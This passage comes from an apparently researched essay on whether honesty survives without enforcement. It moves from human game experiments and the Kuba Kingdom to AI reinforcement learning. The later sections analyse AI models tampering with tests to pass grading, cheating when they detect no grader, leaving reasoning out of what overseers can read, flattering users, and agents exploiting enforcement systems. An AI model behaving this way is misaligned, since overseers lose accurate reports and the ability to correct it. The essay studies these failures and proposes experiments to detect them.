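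Outside the laboratory, the relationship between enforcement and giving looks much weaker. Stagnaro and colleagues asked 707 Americans, and later another 1,705, how much confidence they had in the police and the courts. People with more confidence gave more in the dictator game, but confidence accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in giving.

### Habit or norm

People who have internalized a norm want others to follow it too. One way to test whether enforcement teaches a norm or only a habit is therefore to see whether it makes people more willing to punish strangers.

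The results on punishment conflict. In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand found that those from the cooperative version paid more to punish selfishness towards a third party. Stagnaro and colleagues found no significant difference. People who had been subject to inspections spent 28.4 percent of their money on punishing, compared with 25.6 percent for the others, and any effect seemed to be indirect, arising because they had just been more generous themselves. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as evidence for habit, because the inspections rewarded contributing but not punishing.

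Perhaps the source of the sanctions explains the difference. Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma practise enforcing the rule as well as following it, because they have to refuse to cooperate with defectors themselves, whereas players with an inspector can leave enforcement to him. The Ju/'hoansi, who do their own scolding, are more like the first group. But nobody has tested this explanation by directly comparing the two kinds of sanction in these experiments, and the two teams' punishment games also differed.

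Enforcement in one setting can also affect behaviour in another setting that has none. This is closer to the forager's situation, because her camp still watches people at home while she is away. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical contribution games, with enforcement in only one. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, requiring a minimum contribution of 20 points in one game led people to contribute more in the other. They had become keener to cooperate and more confident that others would. But they were no more trusting in the games that followed, so the effect did not extend far.

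### How long the effect lasts

Peysakhovich and Rand measured giving only once, shortly after the training ended, but they also review two experiments that followed people for longer. Duffy and Ochs (2009) switched players from fixed partners to random ones, and Fréchette and Yuksel (2013) changed the payoffs so that selfish players no longer had any reason to cooperate. In both experiments, cooperation fell sharply when the conditions changed. It was a little higher in the first round after the change than in later rounds, but soon sank to a very low level.

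This suggests that a period of enforcement may not keep people honest for years. It is less clear what faded, because players in these games keep finding out what their partners did, and someone who values cooperation may still stop after a partner exploits her. A forager who learns that everyone else has been eating their honey alone might stop sharing but still believe that people ought to share.

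The kind of incentive also matters. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared monetary and non-monetary punishments and rewards. Fines produced the highest contributions while they lasted. When the incentives ended, contributions did not immediately fall to the level of groups that had never had them, and the effects of rewards persisted much more strongly than those of punishments. Lefebvre and Stenger suggest that people who had been rewarded were still returning the favour. Studies disagree about whether punishments or rewards do more while they are in force, according to a 2025 review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*.

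Habits can also weaken as people gain experience of anonymity. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* describes an experiment in which people came to a laboratory twice and decided whether to share windfalls with strangers, with no material or reputational reason to be generous on either visit. The resulting paper is titled after its finding, "Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation". On this evidence, the forager would gradually learn over many solitary trips that nobody is watching.

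But the traveller also goes home between trips. Peysakhovich and Rand point out that outside the laboratory, people usually return every day to the same incentives, which renew the habit. People may therefore stay honest during short gaps in enforcement, even if the habit decays rapidly once enforcement ends for good. Honesty is less likely to last in someone who moves permanently to a place where nobody minds what she does.

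### Private die rolls in 23 countries

Living under one set of rules for a lifetime might have a stronger lasting effect than doing so for 20 minutes. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, looked for such an effect among 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in a cup and reported the first roll. A report of one to five earned that number of money units, and a six earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so the researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could compare each group's reports with the results expected from honest reporting.

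Students would have earned an average of 2.5 units by reporting honestly, 3.47 by bending the rule and reporting the better of their two rolls, and five by always claiming the best result. Gächter and Schulz ranked countries by an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using data from 2003, at least eight years before the experiment. Students claimed an average of 3.17 units in countries where such violations were less common and 3.53 where they were more common.

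The estimated share of completely honest students ranged from 4 to 87 percent across countries and was lower in those with more rule-breaking. The share who lied to get the maximum was unrelated to a country's level of rule-breaking. Growing up among rule-breakers seems to go with fudging more than with outright lying. Gächter and Schulz suggest that people judge how much dishonesty they can excuse in themselves by how much they see around them.

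This correlation is weak evidence about sanctions themselves, because the index measures how often people break rules. A country could score well because its police are effective or because its citizens are already honest. Honest people may also build better institutions, or something else, such as individualism, may encourage both honesty and good institutions. Gächter and Schulz partly address reverse causation by using data on limits to executive power from 1890 to 1900, which the students in their study could not have influenced. The students' claims were lower where those limits had been stronger. But those institutions may have grown out of even older norms.

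The pattern does not appear everywhere, either. *What Deters Crime?* reports results from a different die task in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. The share of favourable reports ranged only from 56 percent in Portugal to 60 percent in the United States. A result from five countries can't overturn a finding from 23, but it suggests that the size of national differences depends on the task.

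### The Kuba Kingdom

In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) found the opposite relationship in a setting where cause and effect are easier to separate. In the early 17th century, an outsider named Shyaam united villages and small chieftaincies in Central Africa into the Kuba Kingdom. It had police, taxes and courts with juries and several levels of appeal. Rivers marked most of its borders. The Lele, who shared a language family and an origin story with the central Kuba peoples, lived across the Kasai River and never had a centralized state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas wrote that no one in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey.

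Lowes and colleagues studied 499 people, 80 of them Kuba, in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom. Each participant went alone into a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black sides and three white. Before each roll, she privately decided which colour stood for her and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. The roll then determined which envelope the note should go into. She could cheat by switching the colours in her head after the roll.

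The other party should have received 1,500 francs on average but received about 1,000. The Kuba gave about 112 francs less than everyone else, and the central Kuba gave 141 less than the Lele. In another game, participants could pocket some of the money they were dividing. Ten percent of the Kuba did so, compared with 3.8 percent of the others.

The percentages represent about eight Kuba thieves and 16 others, so the theft result depends on very few people. The die game is better evidence because the difference appeared across the range of behaviour. Its rules may have seemed arbitrary, but willingness to follow such rules does seem related to honesty. In an experiment in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, people who followed a rule that reduced their earnings reported lower die rolls a week later (a modest correlation of −0.29).

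Lowes and colleagues suggest that cross-country studies may find the opposite result because groups with strong norms are more likely to build strong states, which would hide any harm the states then do to those norms. This would also explain why the Kuba differed more from the Lele than from the sample as a whole, although these estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Lowes and colleagues found no sign that migration, geography, present income or treatment by colonial governments explained the results. But they studied one kingdom with many institutions, so we can't tell which of them mattered or whether other states had the same effect.

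### How enforcement could replace inner motives

Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when an outside incentive weakens a person's own motive. Stagnaro and colleagues cite two well-known examples. Children who expected a reward for drawing were later less likely to draw when they could choose what to do. When an Israeli daycare centre began fining parents for late pickup, more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for a service. The inspections did not have the same effect, perhaps because nobody in that game could see the inspector's fine as a fair price for holding back money.

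Crowding out of this kind happens within one person over a short time, so it would not by itself explain a difference that has lasted for centuries. Lowes and colleagues draw on a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents decide how much effort to put into teaching their children to dislike cheating. The parents care about what their children do, not how the children feel while doing it.

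If teaching a child honesty takes 0.3 units of effort and prevents misconduct that her parents would count as a loss of 0.5 units, they will teach her. If courts and police then begin to prevent four fifths of that misconduct, teaching prevents a loss of only 0.1 units, less than the effort it takes, so the parents stop. The child behaves well in public but has little reason to be honest when she is alone. As this reasoning predicts, Kuba parents in a survey attached less importance than others to teaching obedience and rule-following. They did not differ significantly on qualities such as imagination, so they were not simply less interested in teaching their children.

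The habit and replacement hypotheses could both be right, because the habit hypothesis is about people who live under enforcement, while the replacement hypothesis is about what they teach their children. A Kuba farmer might have kept honest habits all his life but done little to pass them on.

Tabellini's argument is hard to reconcile with explanations that trace conscience to constant sanction. Gossip and shunning help sustain a costly norm in Gintis's model, but in Tabellini's, effective enforcement gives parents less reason to teach the norm, particularly when enforcement works best among people who are close to each other, as it presumably did in a small camp. If Tabellini is right, children would grow up with less conscience in a camp that caught every breach than in one that caught half. Forager parents may have had good reason to teach honesty because their neighbours could not see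 what happened at a distant honey nest.

### Norms that fade and the capacity that remains

Everyone in these studies already had the human capacity to internalize norms, so the results show what can happen to particular norms, not whether the capacity would have evolved without punishment. That capacity may have evolved through thousands of generations of gossip and punishment, or it could equally have come from a way of learning that first evolved for making tools, as Birch proposes. In either case, a student who keeps giving money away after the inspectors have gone would give the same amount.

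## What the models predict for an AI trained without a lasting reputation

Any capacity a language model has to internalize norms must come from its training, since it has no ancestors who lived in small camps. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. A training program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model can then continue almost any kind of text, including a swindler's letters, so developers train it further to act as a helpful assistant. They give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is a separate episode, and the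 model usually starts the next one with no memory of the last.

The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) compare human graders to jurors, because companies can ask them to apply written rules instead of their own preferences. They also thought the most powerful systems of the time got their abilities from imitating people, not from reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily, especially for tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. This change matters because imitation and reward may train a model to behave differently.

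### How a training update differs from a sanction

When campmates scold the forager for eating honey alone, she loses some goodwill and remembers losing it. She may want honey as much as ever but take more care next time. A model being trained to repair a program might delete a test that the program keeps failing. If the grader detects this, the score is low, and the update changes the model's dispositions so that such deletions become less likely. The model does not remember the episode and has lost nothing that it could have used later.

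Among the human models, the closest parallel to a training update is shunning in Gintis's model, which changes what people value but takes nothing from them. An update also resembles natural selection, since any behaviour that scores well becomes more common, whether or not it is honest. But selection acted on food and children, which did not depend on anyone's opinion. Honey feeds a forager even if nobody sees her eat it. An AI gains from a secret breach only if the breach raises its score, as when the grader sees that a program passes every test but doesn't notice that one test is missing. After release, most of what the AI does leads to no score and no update.

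Leibo and colleagues use "sanction" more broadly, to mean any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval, even if the offender never hears them. For example, a woman who tells her friends that a president behaved appallingly is sanctioning him, and her friends learn what she thinks a president should do. In their formal definition, an agent is sensitive to a sanction if adding it to the agent's memory of an action makes the agent less likely to take that action. They distinguish this from reinforcement because people can learn a norm by hearing about someone else's punishment.

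By this definition, a language model can learn from sanctions before anyone has graded it, because human writing is full of people criticizing one another. A model trained on Wiessner's notes would learn a good deal about what the Ju/'hoansi disapprove of without losing any goodwill itself, but it would not necessarily come to share their disapproval.

### What the missing reputation changes

In the earlier example, a breach gains one unit and the penalty for being caught is five, so cheating is worthwhile when the chance of discovery is below 0.2. A forager who is caught also loses 20 units of future cooperation, which lowers the threshold to 0.04. A model whose record ends with the episode has no future cooperation to lose, so its threshold stays at 0.2. If graders catch one breach in ten, the model gains half a unit per breach on average, while a forager caught at the same rate loses 1.5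 units. Training will therefore strengthen the model's habit of cheating. The deployed model doesn't need to calculate these odds, because the threshold describes which dispositions training favours.

Unlike a forager's neighbours, developers can set the penalty at any level. A penalty of 25 would bring the threshold back to 0.04 with no reputation involved. But graders also wrongly flag some helpful answers. Suppose a helpful answer earns one unit and graders flag 5 percent of them. Answering then earns 0.75 units on average with a penalty of five but loses 0.25 with a penalty of 25, so the model does better by refusing. Leibo and colleagues consider excessive refusal as much of a problem as inappropriate answers.

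A heavier penalty for cheating does not separate an honest model from one that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Suppose each model gets 1,000 programming tasks, 100 of which it can pass only by tampering with the tests. If graders notice all tampering and fail the model for it, both models pass 900 tasks, so training favours neither. If the graders cannot see the tampering in those 100 tasks, the cheater passes all 1,000 and training favours it. Better grading can therefore remove the cheater's advantage, as constant sanction does among people, but cannot by itself make the honest model score higher.

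Something else has to break the tie, and among people it might be the time and attention that calculating takes. Similarly, a rule with an exception for unwatched occasions might be harder for a model to learn than a rule without one. But if training episodes have an obvious sign that someone is grading them, such as an artificial-looking file name, the exception could be very easy to learn.

### Where memory and identity bring reputation back

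Some AI systems now keep notes from one session to the next, or work for long periods under one account name. Leibo and colleagues point out that a companion chatbot needs to remember each user, while a system that provides a service, like a shopkeeper, does not. A user who catches a companion chatbot lying can hold it against the chatbot for months. Their relationship is close to the repeated game in which Rosenstock and O'Connor found that guilt could evolve.

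But the memory can shape the model's values only if it affects training. If developers reward a companion for keeping its users, a lie that loses a user's trust can lower its score, but so can an unwelcome truth. Leibo and colleagues note that many language models already slant their answers towards what users say they believe, and that businesses have good reason to build companions that agree with their customers. A reputation with one person can therefore favour flattery as much as honesty. The forager's reputation was different because many people with different interests contributed to it.

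An AI model has a wider reputation, but thousands of copies share it. If one copy deletes a customer's files, the scandal may harm the developer and lead to retraining long after that copy's task has ended. The developer then has a strong incentive to prevent visible misconduct, much like the parents in Tabellini's model, who care about what their children do, not how the children feel about it. In Kim and Murase's model, lasting reputations make up for missed observations only if everyone agrees on who has a bad one, and an AI agent that can reappear under a new name would prevent that agreement.

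Leibo and colleagues discuss two arrangements that would bring an AI system closer to camp life. Governments could require some systems to register as legal persons, so that courts would have someone to sanction even if nobody could identify the owner. Communities could also run their own models and keep training them on members' reactions, including their criticism of each other. That would restore something like constant sanction, along with two of its problems. Members might leave correcting the model to others, so it might receive too few sanctions. They might also teach it the wrong norms, as a group of users did in 2016 when they coordinated to make the chatbot Tay talk offensively. Leibo and colleagues suggest letting such a model learn new norms but testing them before it acts on them.

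### Which human models survive the change

The human models differ in what they need from other people, so removing lasting reputation affects some much more than others.

| Model | Why people would behave well unobserved | Observation | Punishment | Lasting reputation | Possible counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gintis | They learn costly norms along with useful ones | By teachers | Only as a form of teaching | No | Teaching rules and skills through the same updates |
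| Gavrilets and Richerson | Groups with principled punishers do better | Of every free rider | Yes | No | Keeping the versions whose teams of agents work best |
| Odouard and colleagues | They follow a cooperative majority | Of about half of all acts | Loss of one round's share | No | Imitating what most examples do |
| Rosenstock and O'Connor | Guilt repairs valuable relationships | By the partner | Partner stops cooperating | With one partner | Long dealings with one user |
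| Frank | Others choose honest partners | Of signs of character | Exclusion | Yes, unless emotions are visible | Customers choosing between models |
| Delton and colleagues | They cannot be sure an encounter is the last | By the partner | Partner stops cooperating | With one partner | Uncertainty about which episodes count |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Others distrust people who calculate | Of deliberation | Partner leaves | With one partner | Graders who read the model's reasoning |

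Gintis's model applies best to AI training. Developers teach an AI useful skills and costly rules through the same kind of update, which works without anyone remembering the AI's past behavior. Training also avoids the problem of how the internalizing allele first becomes established, because an update reaches every later copy of the AI at once.

Gintis assumes that learners cannot easily tell which norms put them at a disadvantage. This assumption is weak for an AI because reinforcement learning can expose those norms by trial and error. If ignoring a rule raises the score, training will erode that rule and leave the useful ones intact, even if the model never identifies the rule as a disadvantage. Training therefore resembles Gintis's model, in which teaching sustains a disadvantageous norm and copying successful people undermines it. When developers increase the reward for getting results,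 they may also have to increase the teaching of norms.

In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, selection for individuals who punish on principle also produces individuals who share on principle, but only because a single inherited weight governs both norms. A neural network may not work this way, so developers who train one AI to police another might make it better at catching cheating without making it honest.

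Delton and colleagues' model suggests that an AI's good conduct could spread to unwatched occasions if the AI cannot tell them from watched ones. Leibo and colleagues observe that chatbots often lack information about who they are talking to, or even whether they are in a live demonstration. They would like to give chatbots much more of this context, because appropriate behaviour depends on it. But information about the user, the place and the purpose of a conversation could also help an AI work out whether anyone is checking.

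Hoffman and colleagues' idea would apply if graders could read the model's reasoning and penalize it for considering whether it would be caught. The model might then learn to stop considering this, or it might equally learn to leave it out of the reasoning that graders can read.

### Byrnes's case against expecting a conscience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that rewarding good behaviour is not enough to produce the motive that keeps people honest when they are alone. He describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. One, which he calls Approval Reward, makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire feels good about us and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. It is strongest when the other person is present and paying attention, but imagining their reaction also triggers it. He thinks most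 people consider how they would look to others thousands of times a day, often without noticing.

On this account, the forager carrying honey home gets a small reward at every step because she pictures her campmates' faces. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain pride, which he thinks people feel when they imagine approval from people they admire. On his account, this reward also leads people to adopt norms and mock those who break them. He thinks about 99 percent of people respond this way, and that sociopaths largely lack the reward.

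Most AI reward schemes respond only to what an agent does or brings about, whereas Approval Reward also responds to what a person is thinking. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she sees her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want her to notice it following the rules but to take no pride in following them, so it would have no reason to continue when she looks away. He concludes that AI agents built mainly through reinforcement learning will have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

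Byrnes also gives a reason why selection would favour such a reward over clever calculation. People, especially young ones, often fail to think of a useful strategy or can't be bothered to carry it out. Someone who enjoys fitting in will sometimes do so when it doesn't help her, but she will still make allies more reliably than someone who has to remember that allies are useful. This is the earlier argument about the burden of calculating, and Byrnes doubts it would apply to an AI that plans much better than people do.

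Some independent evidence supports treating approval as a reward. Leibo and colleagues cite brain-imaging research by Izuma and colleagues in which the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, responded to social approval much as it did to other rewards. Approval could therefore reinforce a norm as the norm passes from one person to another. But this finding does not show that the reward is innate, or that it works when nobody else is present. Byrnes attributes the reward to groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified them.

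The theory may also explain too much. Byrnes applies it to someone saving for a car, who he thinks is already enjoying the admiration she imagines from her friends. One critic replied that an idea this flexible is hard to test against its rivals. Another asked how approval could make people start punishing harmless breaches of norms, since nobody would expect punishing to win approval until it was already seen as a sign of commitment. Byrnes answered that anger probably came first, from ordinary conflicts such as two sisters wanting different dinners. People would then have learned to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about, and could win approval by getting angry at the right things.

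Byrnes claims less about unobserved behaviour than about pride. He is sure that Approval Reward discourages secret breaches at least a little and for a while, partly because they resemble earlier occasions when the person was caught. He compares this unease to anxiety about a giant spider in a sealed box, which does not vanish just because one knows the box is secure. Raihani and Bshary similarly suggest that people feel watched even when alone. The feeling could fade with enough safe experience. People can also escape disapproval by avoiding their critics or, if they are powerful enough, by surrounding themselves with flatterers. Byrnes seriously doubts whether building Approval Reward into an advanced AI would work.

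Byrnes grants that language models show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward because they learned to imitate people who have it. Some pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to AI with fully general human-like intelligence. His argument applies most directly to agents that learn from reward alone. It leaves open whether reward training preserves the behaviour that current systems learned by imitating people.

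### What human writing supplies

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Writing a reward that captured every such distinction seemed difficult. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned that people are more likely to want the phone, and that an engineer can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. The model does not need a separate penalty for every object it might wrongly discard. Its training text also includes people's reasons for leaving others' property alone, so it could extend the rule to objects nobody mentioned.

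Knowing a norm is different from valuing it, and human writing describes people who break norms as well as people who follow them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that users can often get a model to drop its values just by asking. A prompt can make the same model act like a righteous person or a psychopath. They describe such failures as a model forgetting which part it should be playing. If so, training on text gives a model the ability to act like someone with a conscience, and later training has to make it do so consistently.

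Developers might instill norms more directly than natural selection could, because training can set what Gintis called a programmable objective function without taking thousands of generations. But developers reward answers and actions rather than writing values into the weights, and different objectives can produce the same behavior. A model with the objective of avoiding cheating would receive the same rewards as one with the objective of avoiding getting caught.

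### Whether moral teaching outlasts incentives

Byrnes and another writer on AI, Matthew Barnett, disagreed in an online exchange about whether a good environment can teach people to be good. Barnett argued that people in societies with effective laws learn that theft and violence rarely benefit them. They come to see such acts as wrong, not just unwise, so they don't turn violent as soon as circumstances change. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, he thinks most people would eventually find it immoral. On this view, the environment matters most, and a model that learned in a good one might keep its principles after leaving it.

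Byrnes replied with examples of useful habits that never become principles. People wear comfortable shoes and sleep on their beds, but they regard these as good ideas, not moral rules. They use bookmarks, but feel no guilt about leaving one out if it would damage a fragile old book. He thinks norms are different because people have an innate drive to adopt the standards of those they admire. If he is right, rewarding a model for good behaviour could teach it to treat honesty as a useful habit, to be dropped when it stops being useful.

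Barnett then narrowed his claim, suggesting that people internalize only the useful behaviours they learn to see in moral terms. Children learn that hitting people is wicked, for example, but nobody teaches them that about shredding banknotes. This version is more promising for language models, since both human writing and developers' written principles present many rules in moral terms. But it does not explain why moral language should have this effect, and the innate drive Byrnes proposes could be why it works on children.

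Barnett explains which rules people treat as moral by arguing that a moral commitment makes others trust them. It is safer to leave someone alone with one's belongings if they think theft is wrong than if they think it is merely unprofitable. This is essentially Frank's argument, so it depends on partners who can recognize sincerity and choose accordingly. A model could still acquire moral commitments by imitating people whose ancestors were chosen this way. But the conditions that originally favoured those commitments would be absent, and Barnett's argument does not establish whether further training would preserve them.

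### Norms as learned conventions

Leibo and colleagues treat a person as something like a language model, which takes in a situation and completes the pattern with a suitable action. They explain appropriate conduct this way, without an innate drive for approval or a central role for reward. People say "hello" when they answer the phone because others do, and if someone replaced every "hello" in their memories with "duck duck duck", they would say that instead. In this theory, a norm is behaviour encouraged by a widespread and customary pattern of approval and disapproval. Newcomers learn it by seeing what others condemn, then help to maintain it by condemning the same things.

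The theory tries to explain how people come to follow a rule when they are alone. Suppose a government introduces a law that conflicts with local custom. At first, people may obey it only near someone who could enforce it. Leibo and colleagues propose that enough repetition moves the rule from explicit memory into the brain's general system for choosing actions, after which people may obey it even in private. As evidence that explicit and internalized rules work differently, they cite patients with damage to the front of the brain, who can still follow rules with effort but make crude remarks to strangers.

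On this view, a written instruction at the start of a conversation works on an AI like a rule someone has just heard, while training that changes the weights works like a custom. Developers who want a norm to hold without reminders should therefore train it into the weights. Deployed models would also need regular correction, because customs change.

It is unclear why repeatedly obeying a rule near an enforcer would lead people to obey it everywhere. If people obey only when an enforcer is present, they repeat the rule together with its exception, and should learn both. Leibo and colleagues' definitions make behaviour depend on context, which includes whether an enforcer is present. A model's weights could store "never delete a failing test" or "never delete a failing test when a grader might look" equally well. Repetition in training is more likely to produce the first rule if the episodes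 vary so much that the presence of a grader does not reliably indicate what to do.

In this theory, a person who follows a norm automatically and criticizes those who break it may only be reproducing two customs out of habit. Such habits would be enough for many practical purposes, but they can change when the surrounding community does. Leibo and colleagues warn that if models learn increasingly from text that other models wrote, and people have no way to correct them, the models' norms could drift away from human values.

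### Predictions that would separate the positions

These arguments suggest three kinds of model that would all behave well under ordinary grading. The first complies because of the grading, as Byrnes expects of agents that learn from reward alone. The second follows the conventions of whatever situation it seems to be in. The third values the norm itself. The table shows how each should respond when researchers change one thing at a time.

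| Change | Complies because of grading | Follows convention | Values the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing sign that nobody will check | More breaches, especially for large gains | Little change if the setting looks familiar | Little change |
| Other agents openly break the rule and nobody objects | Little change while grading continues | More breaches | Little change, and it may object |
| Instructions to play a character who breaks the rule | Little change while grading continues | More breaches | Plays the part in fiction but refuses to do real harm |
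| A record of its conduct follows it into later tasks | Fewer breaches | Little change | Little change |
| More time to think about a private breach | More breaches | Little change | Little change |

The first test works only if the model believes the sign. A conditional cheater with a threshold of 20 percent will behave well and look sincere if it still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone is checking. Researchers would need to measure what the model believes as well as what it does, and to vary how much it can gain by cheating.

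Testing Barnett's suggestion about moral teaching would require a different experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model never to tamper with tests, using the same rewards and number of examples. One copy would learn that tampering deceives the people who rely on the program, and the other would learn that the system rejects altered files. The researchers would then stop rewarding the rule and measure how long each copy keeps following it. If Barnett is right, the first copy should follow it longer. If both abandon it equally fast, presenting a rule in moral terms does not protect it.

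Following Byrnes's argument, researchers could take a model that has learned from human writing and repeatedly measure how honest it is when unobserved as it goes through reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, graders would catch every breach, and in the other they would miss some of the profitable ones. If honesty declines only in the second version, the cause is the reward for undetected cheating, and better grading could prevent the decline. If honesty also declines in the first, training for results is weakening what the model learned from people, even though cheating never raised its score.

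## How trained AI systems behave when sanctions are weak or absent

Most experiments with AI agents compare groups that face sanctions with groups that don't. This measures how much sanctions change behaviour, but not whether the change lasts after the sanctions end. Researchers who study people can test that by withdrawing inspectors and observing how the same people then behave. An incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents attacked another company's computers, offers evidence from outside experiments, though nobody controlled the conditions.

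### Taboos on harmless berries

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learned only from reward and had no human writing to imitate. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12 neural networks, gathered berries in a small grid world. Each of the 24 kinds of berry was worth four points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only one point to that agent. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had harmed it.

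In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate it, the others saw that agent change colour and could fire a beam that took 35 points from the offender and earned the punisher 15. Firing at an innocent agent took 35 points from the target and 20 from the punisher. Other populations had this taboo plus a "silly rule" against eating one of the harmless berries.

Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with both the useful taboo and the silly one avoided it better than those with only the useful one, and they did not relapse into punishing innocent agents, as some of the others did. Köster and colleagues think the silly rule gave agents more practice at punishing, which they had to learn before anyone had a reason to obey. But the extra punishment used up points, and the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of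 training. Boyd and Richerson had argued that punishment can sustain a useless rule as easily as a useful one, and in this experiment the useless rule also helped the group learn the useful one.

Köster and colleagues did not test whether agents still obeyed after the punishment ended. Eating a forbidden but harmless berry earns an agent four points, and being punished loses it 35, so eating the berry gains points on average whenever the chance of punishment is below about 11 percent. If the punishment beam were removed and the agents kept learning, they would probably start eating that berry again. They might also go back to eating the poisonous one, since populations without punishment never learned to avoid it.

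If the learning stopped when the punishment did, the agents would keep avoiding both berries, because nothing could change their habits. An AI model's habits are similarly fixed after release if its developers no longer update its weights. Good behaviour that lasts after training is therefore weak evidence that a model values a norm.

### Gossip among self-interested models

Language models respond strongly to gossip in at least one kind of game. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents took turns deciding whether to give something up so that another agent would receive more. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay a favour or retaliate. In some runs, only the two agents knew what the donor had done, while in others the recipient posted a comment about the donor for everyone to read. The researchers told every agent to pursue its own long-term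 interest, and the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Type | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
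| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Alexander's theory of indirect reciprocity and the assumption that the agents are conditional cheaters both predict this pattern. In other runs, the agents knew which round would be the last. A good reputation is worthless in that round, so a purely selfish agent has no reason to give then or, by the same logic, in any earlier round. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly refused to give in these runs, even with gossip. They also gave less when Zhu and colleagues reduced the value of future rewards. But these were separate runs, so no agent earned a good reputation and then learned that it no longer mattered.

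The instructions also limit what the results can show about values. A model told to be selfish is playing a part, and it may behave quite differently with an ordinary user. The cases where models failed to be selfish are more interesting. GPT-4o Mini gave 36 percent of the time when nobody else would know, and some chat models kept giving in games with a known last round. Zhu and colleagues call this irrational. In people, generosity without prospect of reward is one of the main signs of an internalized norm. In a model, it could also come from an error about the rules of the game. Researchers could check by first asking each agent what it would earn from each choice, then counting only the agents that answer correctly.

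*CoopEval* (2026) found reputation much less useful. Reputation sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated games with the same partner, and models cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. The form of the information may explain part of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written comments with a one or a zero, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the numbers meant.

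### Punishment that does not work as it does in people

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much to contribute to a common pool. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) summarizes the results: traditional models contributed 69 to 94 percent, while reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 percent and explicitly reasoned their way to free riding. Zhu and colleagues think reasoning makes models respond more closely to incentives, and doubt that it makes them less cooperative in general. This would explain why the same kind of model can give nothing without gossip and almost everything with it.

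Punishment may not sustain cooperation among AI agents even while it is available. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment in which four players contribute tokens to a shared pot, and each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. The chance to punish one another sustains contributions among people, but it slightly reduced them among the model agents, regardless of model size. Agents punished in one round were about as likely as others to punish someone in the next. If a sanction has no effect on agents while it is in place, removing it cannot show whether they have internalized a norm.

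Some agents also use punishment for their own ends. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, without being trained or prompted to. Better-designed systems resisted this. Punishing is a sign of principle in Gavrilets and Richerson's model, but Ye and Steinhardt's result means it can't serve as one for AI agents.

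Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to measure norms separately from behaviour. They used four small models in a similar game, played in groups of four over 20 rounds. After each round, they privately asked every agent what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten. Letting agents rate each other and choose partners clearly raised contributions further in only one model. Agents that gave too little received worse ratings, which reduced their chances of starting a group, but they corrected their behaviour only slightly. Group discussion led to a much larger correction.

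Agents also tended to move towards their own stated standard. An agent that had given one token less than it thought right gave, on average, about 0.2 tokens more in the next round. This may be the start of an inner sanction, or the agents may have been keeping their behaviour consistent with their earlier answers, which they could see when they made their choices. For GPT-4o-mini, which often reported no standard, the stated standard did not predict what it did next.

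### The same payoff under different descriptions

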